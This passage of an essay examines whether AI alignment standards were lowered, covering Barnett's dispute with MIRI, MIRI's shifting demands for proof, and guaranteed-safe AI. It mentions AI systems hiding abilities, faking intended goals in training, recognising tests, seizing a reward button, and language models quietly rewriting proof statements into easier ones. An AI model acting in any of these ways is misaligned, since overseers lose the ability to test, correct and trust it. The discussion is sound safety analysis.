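Yudkowsky's 2001 standard excluded any solution that depended on the AI having limited intelligence. Marks's first condition allows such a solution, because a model can pass it just by being too weak to take over. Marks relies on weakness only for the early generations, but people would have to notice when models were no longer too weak, and a model could prevent this by hiding its abilities. The theoretical understanding that MIRI wanted in 2014 would give people something to rely on besides the model's behaviour.

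His second condition also has a drawback. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a 2026 reply to Ngo's preceding post, lists building automated alignment researchers among the mistakes Ngo had identified. Ngo's reason is that making a model better at alignment research is extremely similar to making it better at capabilities research.

Testing would look more like ordinary engineering if people could read a model's intentions from its internal workings. One commenter in the thread cited Anthropic's finding that, in its model Mythos Preview, an internal feature representing concealed or deceptive actions became active while the model wrote the line of configuration that triggered an exploit. Another offered to bet $90 against $10 that no technique of this era will turn out to have come close to tracking deception reliably. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, would judge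 the bet in 30 years. The two positions are compatible, because one successful detection does not show how many deceptions the method misses.

### What bad motives would prove

Ngo mainly contends that the field produced a discrediting amount of rationalization, not that it did a discrediting amount of harm. He doesn't feel able to show that it did more harm than good, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. He proposes that the community treat arguments that rely on such hard-to-judge alternatives as rationalization by default. He would make an exception for people who have shown such integrity that others can be confident they would expose an employer's bad behaviour.

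A commenter replied that they would rather people earnestly do their best at this kind of reasoning, and sometimes rationalize, than follow norms so strict that they rule out many good plans. Another thought ordinary disagreement explained more than motive did. Someone who expects AIs to do most of the alignment work has less reason to fear making AIs more capable, so two honest people can judge the same project very differently. A third pointed out that Ngo's contrarian posts had won him status too. Elsewhere in the thread, Ngo accepted that readers should be more sceptical of him because he recommends sacrifices when he already has money and prestige from his time at OpenAI.

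The thread also contained evidence against his account. Yudkowsky, who has held the field to some of its highest standards, had praised a follow-up paper that used human feedback to train models to summarize text. He said he was happy the researchers had realized that the method breaks down under too much pressure, and had measured how much. He was praising them for studying a weakness of RLHF, which is well short of accepting it as a solution. Even so, Ngo called the praise surprising and useful evidence, and said it might move him a bit towards thinking that the work was a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

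Christiano has argued that RLHF was not very important to ChatGPT, and that ordinary training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Ngo answered with OpenAI's finding that its raters preferred an InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. Beth Barnes, another researcher, thought this probably exaggerated the benefit, because the model had been trained to suit those raters. Ngo first wrote that this didn't change his point much, then conceded that it could plausibly lower the 100-fold figure a lot. He still thought it suspect that Christiano had not mentioned the result. He may be right, but Christiano's motives don't affect how much RLHF improved the models.

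A success standard for AI is too low if a system could meet it and still cause the disaster it is meant to prevent, whatever the motives of the people who set it. Similarly, a lift company might ask for fewer inspections to save money, but an engineer would find out whether fewer were enough by studying how lifts fail. Bad motives would not show that a standard had fallen, and honest people can also come to demand less without noticing.

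Motive matters more for assurance. When a developer judges its own model and keeps part of the evidence private, outsiders have to take some of its claims on trust. If they know the developer gains by being easily satisfied, they have good reason to ask for stronger evidence or an independent judge. This holds whether the target is shared values, obedience or avoiding a takeover.

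## The countercharge that MIRI researchers raised their own standard

Critics of the companies can also change what they ask for without saying so. Matthew Barnett, who became active in LessWrong's alignment debates in 2019, thinks some MIRI researchers did this. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he argues that they had treated one problem as a hard part of alignment, and that OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, showed it was easier than they had thought. He wanted Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger to acknowledge this.

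### What Barnett claims

A utility function is a rule that scores every possible outcome. Barnett focuses on "value identification", the problem of giving a computer a utility function whose scores match human judgments. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't solve this problem, because it could lie about what it knows or stay silent. Even with the function, people might be unable to make an AI care about it.

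Barnett's argument has four steps:

1. MIRI's researchers used to think it would be hard to specify such a function, even one only as accurate as an average person's judgment. They thought it would also be hard to make an AI care about maximizing it.
2. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally does what its user means. People will soon be able to ask a model like it whether an outcome is good or bad, and use the answers as the function.
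3. Specifying human values is therefore easier than MIRI made it sound.
4. MIRI's researchers should conclude that alignment is at least somewhat easier than they thought.

He does not claim that MIRI expected AIs to fail to understand human values, and the post opens with a warning against that reading. He also does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that alignment as a whole is easy.

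In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked how the function would help. He described a plan in which a language model grades a more capable AI's behaviour during training, on the assumption that someone finds a way to make that AI adopt the intended goal. Barnett accepted this as roughly his proposal and said the general strategy was more likely than not to work. Kokotajlo replied that the assumption sounded like "basically the whole alignment problem". Even if Barnett is right about the history, it is unclear how much of the problem GPT-4 has removed.

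### The wish, the cauldron and the cancer cure

Barnett's earliest evidence is Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In its main example, your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you have a device that grants wishes. You wish for her to be far from the centre of the building, and an explosion throws her body out. You also wanted her alive and unhurt, but you left that out of the wish. Yudkowsky wrote that a message describing all the judgments you would make could be finite, but not short. Barnett takes this to mean that the hard part is getting one ordinary person's judgments into the wish, and he thinks GPT-4 comes close to supplying them.

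In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He said most of the critical work was in designing a good process for learning values and correctly connecting the result to the component of the AI that chooses actions. This supports Barnett's claim that MIRI considered both parts hard.

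A 2017 version of MIRI's technical agenda supports both sides. It describes a hypothetical system that tries to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. The agenda argues that even a system clever enough to work out what its makers intended would still need to be built to pursue it, just as people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasant don't give up contraceptives. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger now defend this position. But the agenda also calls it implausible, if not impossible, to write out an operator's full intentions in a form a machine can read, and proposes that the AI learn them from data instead, as a program learns to recognize cats. GPT-4 learned a great deal about human values in roughly this way, so its success is evidence that learning them is less difficult, but not that writing them out by hand is.

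The passage that best supports Barnett comes from Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed. Its entry on the complexity of value says that building a nice AI might not be especially hard if the right thing were simple to encode. It says that building one is hard because niceness takes a lot of work to specify, not because AIs naturally want to be nasty. A reader could reasonably expect that an easy way to specify niceness would remove much of the difficulty.

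### The replies from MIRI

In the comment thread, Yudkowsky said he had never, since 1996, thought that superintelligences would find it hard to predict what humans would approve of. He said the hard part was getting human values into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of those values mattered because it made this harder. He compared GPT-4's good predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which the machine might well need but which give no reason to expect it to work.

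Soares quoted the abstract of his paper on value learning, which says that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". Barnett had quoted the same paper's remark that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Both quotations are accurate, and the paper treats both extracting preferences and getting a machine to act as intended as difficult.

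Barnett later added a note to his post complaining that all three men had answered a claim he had explicitly said he wasn't making. The complaint was fair, at least about their first replies. After he explained the difference again, Bensinger said he now understood it better, but added that he didn't think MIRI "ever considered this an important part of the alignment problem". Barnett answered with another Arbital entry, about a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory". According to the entry, such a function "probably solves the whole problem", and as of 2017 nobody had made a formal proposal for one that survived criticism. The entry is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's belief that MIRI had never considered this important. But GPT-4 gives something like an average person's opinion, which falls well short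 of what the function would return, so the entry doesn't show that MIRI would have accepted GPT-4's answers as a solution.

Yudkowsky addressed Barnett's claim more directly in 2024, in the comments on the essay about wishes. He said a perfect evaluator of outcomes might simplify some approaches to alignment, but that these would still be too hard because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue any particular goal. He added that the evaluator would have to exist physically. If it were a person pressing a button, a powerful AI might learn to drug the person or seize the button.

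In that discussion, a commenter separated two arguments from the complexity of human values. The first is that people cannot control which goals an AI ends up with, and values so complex are unlikely to arise by chance. The second is that complex values are hard to describe and therefore hard to give to an AI. GPT-4 weakens only the second argument. But someone else pointed out that the first argument works even if values are only slightly complex. If human values take N bits to specify, the chance of getting them by luck is about 1 in 2^N, which is already less than one in a quadrillion for 50 bits. If MIRI researchers had only ever meant the first argument, it would be puzzling that they emphasized complexity so much.

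Bensinger questioned whether a machine that states human judgments is much use. He argued that a programmer could tell an AI to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody thinks this solves part of alignment. Others replied that the person on the phone would be slow and know nothing about the situation, while a language model could be part of the AI and share the AI's knowledge.

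Bensinger also expects caring to be harder than understanding because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs: the bad reasoning behind them tends to cause mistakes elsewhere too. Caring less about human welfare, he argued, doesn't make an AI worse at astrophysics. A commenter objected that developers decide what training punishes, so they can punish bad behaviour just as they punish false beliefs. Bensinger answered that an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes it will get further by doing what its programmers want, would do just as well in training as an AI with the intended goal. Testers face the same difficulty with a model that can recognize tests, and GPT-4's good answers do not remove it.

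### What the cauldron was for

Bensinger, who had worked on the write-ups that used the cauldron example, said it was about a gap in theory. Filling a bucket seems simple, yet nobody could formally describe an optimizing agent that would reliably do it without serious side effects. He said it would never have occurred to him to treat a neural network's ability to fill a real bucket as an important test.

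An unconvinced commenter remembered MIRI saying "over and over again" that nobody knew how to direct a general-purpose AI to do simple, limited tasks without it wanting to take over the world. He thought GPT-4 was roughly such an AI, and that people gave it such tasks every day. MIRI's researchers had in mind a much more powerful system that pursues a goal as far as it can, and GPT-4 is weak evidence of how such a system would behave. But the cauldron story doesn't make this restriction obvious, and many readers took it as a prediction about ordinary instructions. Bensinger conceded that MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of "inner alignment", meaning whether an AI adopts the goal its developers train it towards.

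### Whether ordinary moral judgment is enough

One participant in the thread, Vaniver, did defend a higher standard. He agreed that GPT-4 was "pretty good" at extracting human preferences, but thought that a good outcome would require much more as AI became more powerful. He didn't consider this a new demand, because CEV had always required more than present human judgment. Another participant found this slippery, since the essay's example of a failed wish involved a mother in a burning building, which doesn't require great moral insight.

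Barnett pointed out that Yudkowsky would rather enhance human intelligence than build an AI from scratch, although enhanced humans would not have superhuman moral judgment. Vaniver replied that Yudkowsky probably saw this as the least bad option, and that even a very good person might destroy the world if given godlike power.

Bensinger rejected Vaniver's diagnosis. He would settle for an AI that built the technology to scan human brains and run them on computers, and then shut itself down. It would need to be "corrigible", meaning it would let people correct it and switch it off, but it wouldn't have to solve moral philosophy. He guessed that making a superintelligent AI corrigible takes far less information than making it behave like a trustworthy human, and that CEV takes far more than either. He doubted that anyone could achieve even this modest goal.

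### The household robot

A year later, Barnett stood by his argument but thought he had worded it carelessly and had been wrong to argue within MIRI's framing. He restated it as a claim about the wider community. He wrote that around 2015 people on LessWrong commonly expected a general AI to follow a subtly wrong goal to its logical extreme, but that current language models don't usually treat instructions this way.

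Barnett had made a similar complaint about household robots. In a 2019 blog post, Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov described a robot that is told to clean a house and breaks things because nobody thought to tell it not to. They set aside the problem of robots meeting situations unlike those in training. Barnett asked readers to imagine that, between 2024 and 2029, someone builds a robot that cleans well, breaks no vases and lets its owner switch it off. He thought this would solve a substantial part of the problem the post described, but he expected many people on LessWrong to say that the problem had only ever been a stepping stone to harder ones.

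The replies support him only in part. Shah, who helped write the example, had openly changed his mind. He said that when he joined the field in late 2017, he thought the task was to construct a utility function for an AI, a view he called "clearly wrong". By about the middle of 2019 he was less worried about small errors in specifying values. He also warned against reading too much into posts and papers written for machine-learning researchers, because reviewers could reject a paper for mentioning the dangers of very advanced AI.

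Christiano said he had expected AI systems to become good at predicting human approval long before they became catastrophically dangerous. His main worries were about systems whose plans people could not understand, and systems that behaved well only until they could safely stop doing so. But he shared some of Barnett's frustration, and thought Yudkowsky had not really acknowledged how different 2023 looked from what his writing had led readers to expect.

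Someone else in the discussion quoted an older comment warning that a method might help with housecleaning robots but stop working at some point before superintelligence. Barnett read it as a call for methods that keep working, which is compatible with counting a good robot as progress. The comment shows that some people drew this distinction before language models made it convenient, but not that everyone who used the robot example did.

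### A higher standard, a new estimate or a new emphasis

Barnett's evidence does not show that MIRI's researchers raised their standard. Yudkowsky's stated target became less demanding, going from CEV in 2004 to a minimum of a pivotal act in 2022, and Bensinger's brain-scanning AI is similarly limited. MIRI would have raised its standard if it had promised to count human-level specification of values as success and then refused to, but none of the passages contains that promise.

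Barnett has a better case that the estimate of difficulty should have changed, at least for specifying values. Martin Randall, who commented on the post later, said the whole community had changed its estimate. In his account, people thought in 2007 that only a superintelligence could extract human values in a usable form, and that it would kill them before they could benefit. By 2023, GPT-4 could do a decent job of this safely. But Randall thought this dealt with only part of one item on Yudkowsky's 2022 list of 43 lethal difficulties, leaving enough "to kill us ~42.5 times".

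MIRI's researchers did make some admissions. Bensinger had said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well so early, and that this changed some of their views. Yudkowsky said that language models might be a small reason for hope, but that the success of deep learning, whose workings are so hard to understand, was a huge reason for pessimism. These views are consistent, because someone can find one part of a problem easier than expected and still think the whole has become harder. But the admissions were brief, and a reader of MIRI's earlier work would have had to search for them.

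MIRI researchers clearly changed their emphasis. In 2017 Soares presented learning values and connecting them to an AI's actions as two parts of the critical work. He later wrote that he had "long said" most of the problem was pointing a powerful AI at anything at all. The worry about making an AI care does appear in the older texts, so he and his colleagues didn't invent it after GPT-4. But it appeared alongside worries about specification, and the stories that people remembered were mostly about badly specified wishes.

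### Answering the charge in advance

In 2026 a LessWrong commenter said in advance that progress on the moderately difficult parts of alignment would not much change his view of the hardest ones, so that nobody could later accuse him of moving the goalposts. He imagined a method for understanding the inner workings of an AI that needs a little extra work with each new generation. People might then call the problem mostly solved, he said, when they had solved only the easy half.

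Another commenter thought the moderately difficult parts might matter more than the first commenter had suggested. If the plan is for AIs slightly weaker than a superintelligence to do the remaining alignment work, this commenter reasoned, people only need to keep things safe until those AIs exist. The first commenter replied that making such AIs safe enough to trust with the work would already require solving most of the hardest parts.

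Announcing a position in advance is fairer than revising it after the results come in, but someone who lists only the results that won't change his mind gives other people no way to show that he is wrong. Soares did better in the exchange with Barnett, when he named something he didn't expect the next models to be able to do.

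## Whether proof was ever required, and whether it could be had

Many people remember the early standard as a rule that nobody should switch on a powerful AI until someone had proven it Friendly. A 2026 finding that one model's risk is acceptably low would be a very large retreat from that rule, but the retreat is smaller if Yudkowsky and his colleagues required something else.

### The record from 2001 to 2013

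The 2001 book is an unlikely source for such a rule. Yudkowsky did describe an AI that creates zero risk, but in a section where he invites readers to imagine perfection before they learn what they must give up. His example of perfect software there has twenty lines of code and a telepathic user interface. Neither the opening definition of Friendly AI nor the closing recommendations require a proof, and near the end Yudkowsky writes, "The risk cannot be eliminated." He complained that people who want to ban a frightening technology cannot accept, or plan for, a nonzero chance of failure. He also doubted that any law could guarantee a Friendly AI, since outsiders might check a design for the right features but not whether its programmers had fooled themselves.

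He did want to know that the AI was safe. He asked whether an AI's changing philosophy would be "knowably Friendly", and said that in a way the whole book was about this question. But people know many things without a formal proof.

By 2004, Yudkowsky was using mathematical language to describe what Friendly AI required. His first requirement in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* was to maintain a "well-specified abstract invariant", a property that stays the same through every change, in a goal system that modifies itself. He thought this was relatively straightforward in theory.

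Luke Muehlhauser, who led MIRI in 2013, collected several of Yudkowsky's later uses of "provable" in a footnote to MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. In the clearest, from a mailing list in September 2005, Yudkowsky wrote that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct by itself within the age of the universe. Engineers prove such designs correct by choosing intermediate results and letting a machine check the steps. He hoped that an AI could do the same for changes to its own code, once it could reason at least as well as a human mathematician. The AI would therefore write most of these proofs itself, long after its programmers had finished.

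Around 2006, he described proof as "one way" for an AI to keep its goals stable through many self-modifications. But in December 2008, he wrote that the only way he could see to create a Friendly AI was through a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications". That October, he had also used the phrase "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining it, and a reader who saw only that phrase could easily think he wanted a proof that the whole AI was safe.

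The AI researcher Ben Goertzel understood the institute in roughly this way. He had held the title of Director of Research there while it helped fund his open-source AI project, OpenCog. In a 2010 essay published by IEET, a technology think tank, he attributed to the institute a "Scary Idea" that building advanced AI without a "provably non-dangerous" design would very probably end the human race. He said he was only approximating a view that different people worded differently, and that they rarely explained what "provably" meant.

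Goertzel had some reason for his reading. After he wrote about his own project, commenters told him that creating a general AI without a proof of Friendliness amounted to killing everyone. One compared going ahead with less than 100% certainty to the Holocaust, though Goertzel thought this commenter probably had no direct connection to the institute. At least some of the institute's admirers held the strong standard in 2010.

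Goertzel (2005), in the mailing-list message *Formal Verification of Functional Programs*, had also asked for proofs, writing that formally verifying software "would seem to be a prerequisite to safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Another list member had objected that no procedure can verify every possible program. Goertzel answered that he meant proving particular properties, such as that two parts of a program that share memory can never interfere. Without such proofs, bugs might stop a supposedly Friendly design from being Friendly. This is compatible with what he wrote in 2010, because a program without such bugs could still pursue terrible goals.

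When Muehlhauser first wrote his post, he could not find an example of Yudkowsky using the phrase "provably Friendly". He guessed that Yudkowsky, if he had used it, meant proofs about the AI's internal structure rather than its behaviour in the physical world. A reader later sent Muehlhauser the passages from 2005 and 2008, and he added them in October 2014. He wrote that MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase because so many people took it as a 100% guarantee.

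Yet Muehlhauser also gave MIRI's message as a slogan: if researchers prove an AI correct, it might work, but "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." This makes proof necessary but not sufficient. A footnote softens the claim by adding that MIRI did not expect to verify an entire AI, or to need to, and that one possibility was to verify only the top layer that controls the rest.

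### What Rabin's proof left out

Muehlhauser used an example from cryptography to explain why proof is not sufficient. In 1979, Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could undo his encryption only if they could find the factors of a large number. Nobody knows how to do this quickly when the number is large enough, so people called the system "provably secure".

Ron Rivest, another cryptographer, soon pointed out that an attacker who could trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice would find the whole system much easier to break. Rabin's method squares a message and keeps the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. Suppose n is 77, or 7 × 11. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, and sends the user the remainder, 23. To decrypt 23, the user has to find a number whose square leaves that remainder. The four possible answers are 10, 32,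 45 and 67. If the user answers 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, then finds the largest number that divides both 35 and 77, which is 7, one of the secret primes. An answer of 32 would reveal 11 in the same way. An answer of 10 or 67 would reveal nothing, and the attacker would have to try again.

Rabin's theorem was correct, but it covered an attacker who had only the encrypted message, whereas this one also had a user willing to decrypt messages. Other attackers have learned secrets from a system's error messages or a computer's power use, which security proofs do not usually cover either.

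The proof also rests on the assumption that factoring is hard, which nobody has proven. Some proofs are also wrong. In 2007, researchers presented a new kind of digital signature as provably secure, and two years later others showed that it was easy to break. The four-page proof of one theorem contained an error that nobody had noticed.

MIRI drew the same lesson for AI. Nobody can be certain that a formal statement of Friendliness captures everything people care about, or that a long proof contains no mistake. Muehlhauser thought the statement would be much harder to get right for Friendliness than for encryption, because Friendliness involves a lot of philosophy and humans are notoriously bad at it.

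### Why errors add up

Although proofs can fail in all these ways, Yudkowsky badly wanted them because of the number of steps involved. Suppose an AI rewrites itself 10,000 times, and each rewrite has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of corrupting its goals. Each rewrite looks very safe, but the chance that none of them corrupts its goals is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%.

| Self-modifications | If each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failure | If each has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of failure |
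|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 37% |

Testing is a poor way to establish such low failure rates. To be 95% confident that a rate is below one in a million, engineers would need about three million trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the real rewrites.

Yudkowsky pointed out in a 2005 comment that a proof's axioms might be inconsistent, so proof does not give certainty. But if they are consistent, a valid proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, because there are "no independent sources of failure". A wrong specification or a faulty proof checker could ruin every rewrite at once, but this danger does not grow with each rewrite.

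Suppose the chance of such a shared fault is 5%. With proofs, the AI has a 95% chance of keeping its goals, whether it rewrites itself ten times or 10,000 times. Without proofs, if each rewrite carries a 1-in-10,000 risk of changing its goals, that chance is 99.9% after ten rewrites but 37% after 10,000. On these invented figures, proof becomes the safer method after about 500 rewrites. For an AI that changes itself only a few times, careful work without proof could be safer than a proof based on a doubtful specification.

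In a later forum discussion, Yudkowsky gave the same reason with a billion modifications instead of 10,000. He denied that Friendly AI was about perfect safety. He wanted to avoid a separate risk at each modification, and thought this looked possible because the process starts inside a computer chip, which behaves very predictably. He also thought a high standard led to better research. He argued that someone content with a plan that seems 40% likely to work will never study it closely enough to discover that its real chance is almost zero.

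The arithmetic depends on assumptions that may not hold. It treats each failure as permanent, although a sound version of the AI might notice a corrupted one and restore the original. It also assumes that the AI changes itself very many times without people checking the result. In the same discussion, another participant argued that progress might be slow enough for some people to restrain early AIs while others finished a design that everyone could trust. Yudkowsky accepted extra safeguards only as fallbacks. He thought they could warn people to abandon a bad approach, but he expected careless developers to fix the immediate problem and continue.

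Muehlhauser's "definitely won't work" is therefore too strong. Many unproven changes, each with its own risk, can make failure nearly certain, but it doesn't follow that every AI without a proof will fail. His post also makes a weaker claim, that proofs give more confidence than people could otherwise have, all else equal. The argument about errors supports this weaker claim much better.

### Three things one might prove

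The people in this dispute used "proof" for at least three different claims about an AI.

| Claim to prove | What the proof requires | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI will behave safely in the world | An accurate formal description of the world and of harm | Commenters who wrote to Goertzel, on the natural reading of what they said |
| Each self-modification is sound, so the AI keeps its goals | A formal statement of the goals and of what counts as keeping them | Yudkowsky, from 2005 |
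| A program conforms to its specification | A formal specification of the program | Goertzel, in 2005 |

Each of these proofs could succeed and the AI could still be dangerous in some other way. A proof that an AI keeps its goals would apply to bad goals as well as good ones. A proof that a program conforms to its specification doesn't show that the specification is right. Three computer scientists made this point in 1979 with an imaginary programmer who learns that 20,000 lines of code have passed an automatic verifier. The programmer knows that the program is formally correct, but doesn't know the limits within which it will work or what will happen outside them.

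MIRI does not appear to have required a proof of safe behaviour in the world. In 2013 it explicitly rejected the idea that anyone could have a complete guarantee, and in an earlier summary, the first key idea it listed about Friendly AI was that nobody can guarantee the final outcome. Critics who measure the decline from a promise of proven safety are therefore using a standard that some of MIRI's admirers held.

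The institute did ask for very strong assurance that an AI would keep its goals while improving itself. A developer's finding that one model's risk is acceptably low does not provide comparable assurance. The difference does not matter much if the finding covers only a fixed model in stated uses, because the old requirement was about self-modification. But the requirement becomes relevant again as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. If developers then relied on the same kind of finding for the whole series of successors, they would be accepting much weaker assurance than Yudkowsky wanted in 2008.

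MIRI itself may have been the first to lower the standard. In a 2013 blog post, its slogan was that proof is required, while in its 2014 research agenda it asked for a theoretical understanding of why confidence in a system is justified. The comparison is not exact, because a blog post and a research agenda are different kinds of writing. But someone can understand why a bridge stands without having a formal proof that it will, so on the wording alone MIRI was asking for less in 2014. This was well before companies had language models to sell.

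### Guaranteed-safe AI and its critics

Other researchers later made a more ambitious demand for proof. David Dalrymple, who directed a programme at ARIA, a UK government agency that funds high-risk research, set out the case in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023). He argued that testing would be too unreliable because a powerful AI might exploit situations beyond human experience. Even Go programs far stronger than any human had turned out to have surprising weaknesses. He noted that fewer than 0.4% of papers at the top AI conferences mentioned mathematical proof or similar methods.

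He believed it would eventually be possible to build mathematical models, open to human inspection, of the physical and social conditions that people need to flourish. In 2024, he and others described a general approach they called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of what counts as safe in that model, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification.

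This attempts to prove that an AI will behave safely in the world, which goes further than what MIRI wanted. But Dalrymple also reduced the scope. He conceded that formally verifying a fully general AI may be impossible, and hoped instead to use such an AI to write specifications for ambitious tasks and then produce solutions that people could certify. The 2024 proposal also allows for some risk. For a machine that makes DNA, for example, a proof would show that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative limit, which someone would still have to choose.

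Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argued that the world cannot be specified well enough for strong guarantees in the near future. He wrote that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the physical world is not such a system. His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to guarantee that bugs in its onboard software would not make it fail, but the guarantee did not cover a short circuit or the landing itself. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

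Biology is harder. Dickson argued that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need to start with a detailed description of the body. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain in the same detail would produce more than a billion terabytes.

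Dickson also asked how anyone could tell that the machine in front of them was the one the proof described. A buyer would need to inspect its circuits for defects and hidden changes, and a person using a chatbot over the internet could not inspect them at all. A mathematical proof is convincing partly because anyone can check it, and this advantage largely disappears when the proof is about a physical object in someone else's building.

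Steve Omohundro, who helped write the 2024 proposal, replied that nobody had proposed the plan Dickson was attacking. Under Omohundro's plan, a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the machine would make only those. He did not propose to calculate which sequences are harmful. The proof would show only that the machine keeps to the list, even if a hostile AI controls the computer that sends the orders.

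Omohundro's general plan is to put a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and the world. The AI can reason in any way, but it must give the gatekeeper a proof that each action it proposes meets a formal specification. Checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one, so a small, trustworthy program could do the checking even if the AI were hostile. Omohundro thinks safe engineering often already follows known rules. For example, engineers have rules for designing bridges, and someone could write these in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. An AI could then design a bridge and prove that it follows every rule.

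Another participant objected that the rules for bridges assume an engineer who wants the bridge to stand. He thought he could deliberately design a bridge that followed all the rules and still collapsed. The rules work partly because honest people fill in what the rules leave out. Rabin's system had the same weakness, since its proof was correct but did not cover what the attacker did. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, and said this was why people needed much stricter specifications.

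They also discussed the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, after a container ship lost electrical power and struck a pier. Omohundro cited it as an example of flawed safety engineering. A commenter asked how anyone could prove that the ship would not lose power. The proof is impossible with a model based on fundamental physics and trivial with a circuit diagram, because power supplies in circuit diagrams never fail. Omohundro conceded that in general people cannot prevent physical failures, but thought they could put accurate limits on how likely failures are and how much damage they do. If so, the result is an argument that the risk is acceptable, with proofs for some of its steps.

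Omohundro also pointed out that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, if a safety property holds in every situation that fits a set of axioms, then a proof of it exists. But this only helps if the axioms describe the real system. For the ship, the theorem guarantees a proof about the circuit diagram, but not that the diagram is accurate.

Dickson has the better argument about proving that an AI will do no harm in general, but Omohundro has the better one about narrow barriers such as the list of DNA sequences. But even narrow proofs take a lot of work. An engineer who joined the discussion reported that chip designers, who work with exact ones and zeros, formally verify only small parts of a design and test the rest. In one project, a proof that a circuit divides numbers correctly took seven and a half hours of computer time.

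ARIA has kept the programme's aims. According to the notice now attached to Dalrymple's document, the agency reorganized its research in August 2026 and moved this work into a broader area called "Trust Everything, Everywhere". ARIA wrote that the founding beliefs still hold, the area's remit continues in full, and the change affected no active funding. This is evidence that the agency has not given up on the idea, but it doesn't show whether anyone can specify the world well enough for the proofs to work.

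### What better theorem proving changes

By January 2026, language models were solving mathematical problems and using Lean to check their proofs. This is relevant to Yudkowsky's 2005 hope, which depended on an AI that could reason roughly as well as a human mathematician. It also weakens the old practical objection that long proofs about software take too much skilled human work.

Suppose the progress continued until an AI could immediately find a proof of any provable statement. Ordinary software would benefit enormously. Developers could ask for a program together with a proof that no input would make it reveal a password, and Goertzel's 2005 prerequisite would be within reach. Omohundro expects AI to make cyberattacks much more common and sophisticated, so he would have good reason to welcome this even if it did nothing else.

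Even a perfect prover would need a statement to prove, and nobody knows how to state formally what a large language model is trying to do. If programmers had written an AI's goals in code, they could at least begin to say what it would mean for a new version to keep them, but developers train large language models instead of writing their goals. Dalrymple noted in 2023 that formal methods could already handle some networks with more than 100 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. But Omohundro thinks verifying the inner workings of the kind of network behind today's language models is unlikely to be practical, so he proposes a gatekeeper outside the model. His plan replaces the sort of proof MIRI wanted, about the AI's own goals, with proofs about its actions.

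Omohundro expects language models to help with specification too, by translating textbooks, design manuals and scientific papers into formal statements. This would be most useful in fields where people have already written down good rules. But the translation can be wrong even when the proof is valid. In January 2026, a member of a programmers' mailing list warned that language models produce faulty proofs as well as faulty code, and sometimes rewrite the original statement into something easier to prove. A proof checker would accept a valid proof of the easier statement.

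A mathematician can catch this by comparing the new statement with the original theorem, which is usually short and familiar. There is no agreed original for "this action will not harm anyone", so the people checking a specification would have to decide what it should require.

Dickson granted that AI would probably help prove theorems, but doubted that it would help much with modelling the world until it was superintelligent, when it would be too late. Gains in mathematics do not test the prediction about modelling. A better test would be whether an AI could formally model how a virus affects the body well enough to predict the results of laboratory experiments nobody had yet done.

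## Whether the narrower goal still covers the original danger

MIRI relaxed its demand for proof, and between 2004 and 2022 Yudkowsky and his colleagues also narrowed the goal, from a future that humanity would want on reflection to an AI that completes a single hard task without killing everyone. So companies didn't start the narrowing, although they may have taken it further. Whether meeting the narrower goal would still protect people from the original danger depends largely on what happened to the requirements it leaves out.

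### How MIRI narrowed its goal

Bensinger gave this history in a reply to *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, which argues that aiming an AI at a goal and choosing the goal should have separate names. He based it partly on a brief conversation with Yudkowsky.

According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky's institute could have defined Friendly AI more narrowly in 2001. It chose a broad definition because it wanted researchers to keep asking how powerful AI could lead to good long-run outcomes, and doubted that anyone else would. CEV seemed the obvious way to get those outcomes.

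By 2014, Stuart Russell and MIRI both wanted a replacement for "the Friendly AI problem" and disliked Bostrom's "control problem". Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation, and both began to use it. It gradually emerged that they had meant different things by the old term. Russell meant giving an AI good goals that defer to humans. MIRI meant good behaviour, however people achieved it, so its version of alignment also included limiting an AI's abilities or confining it to a secure environment.

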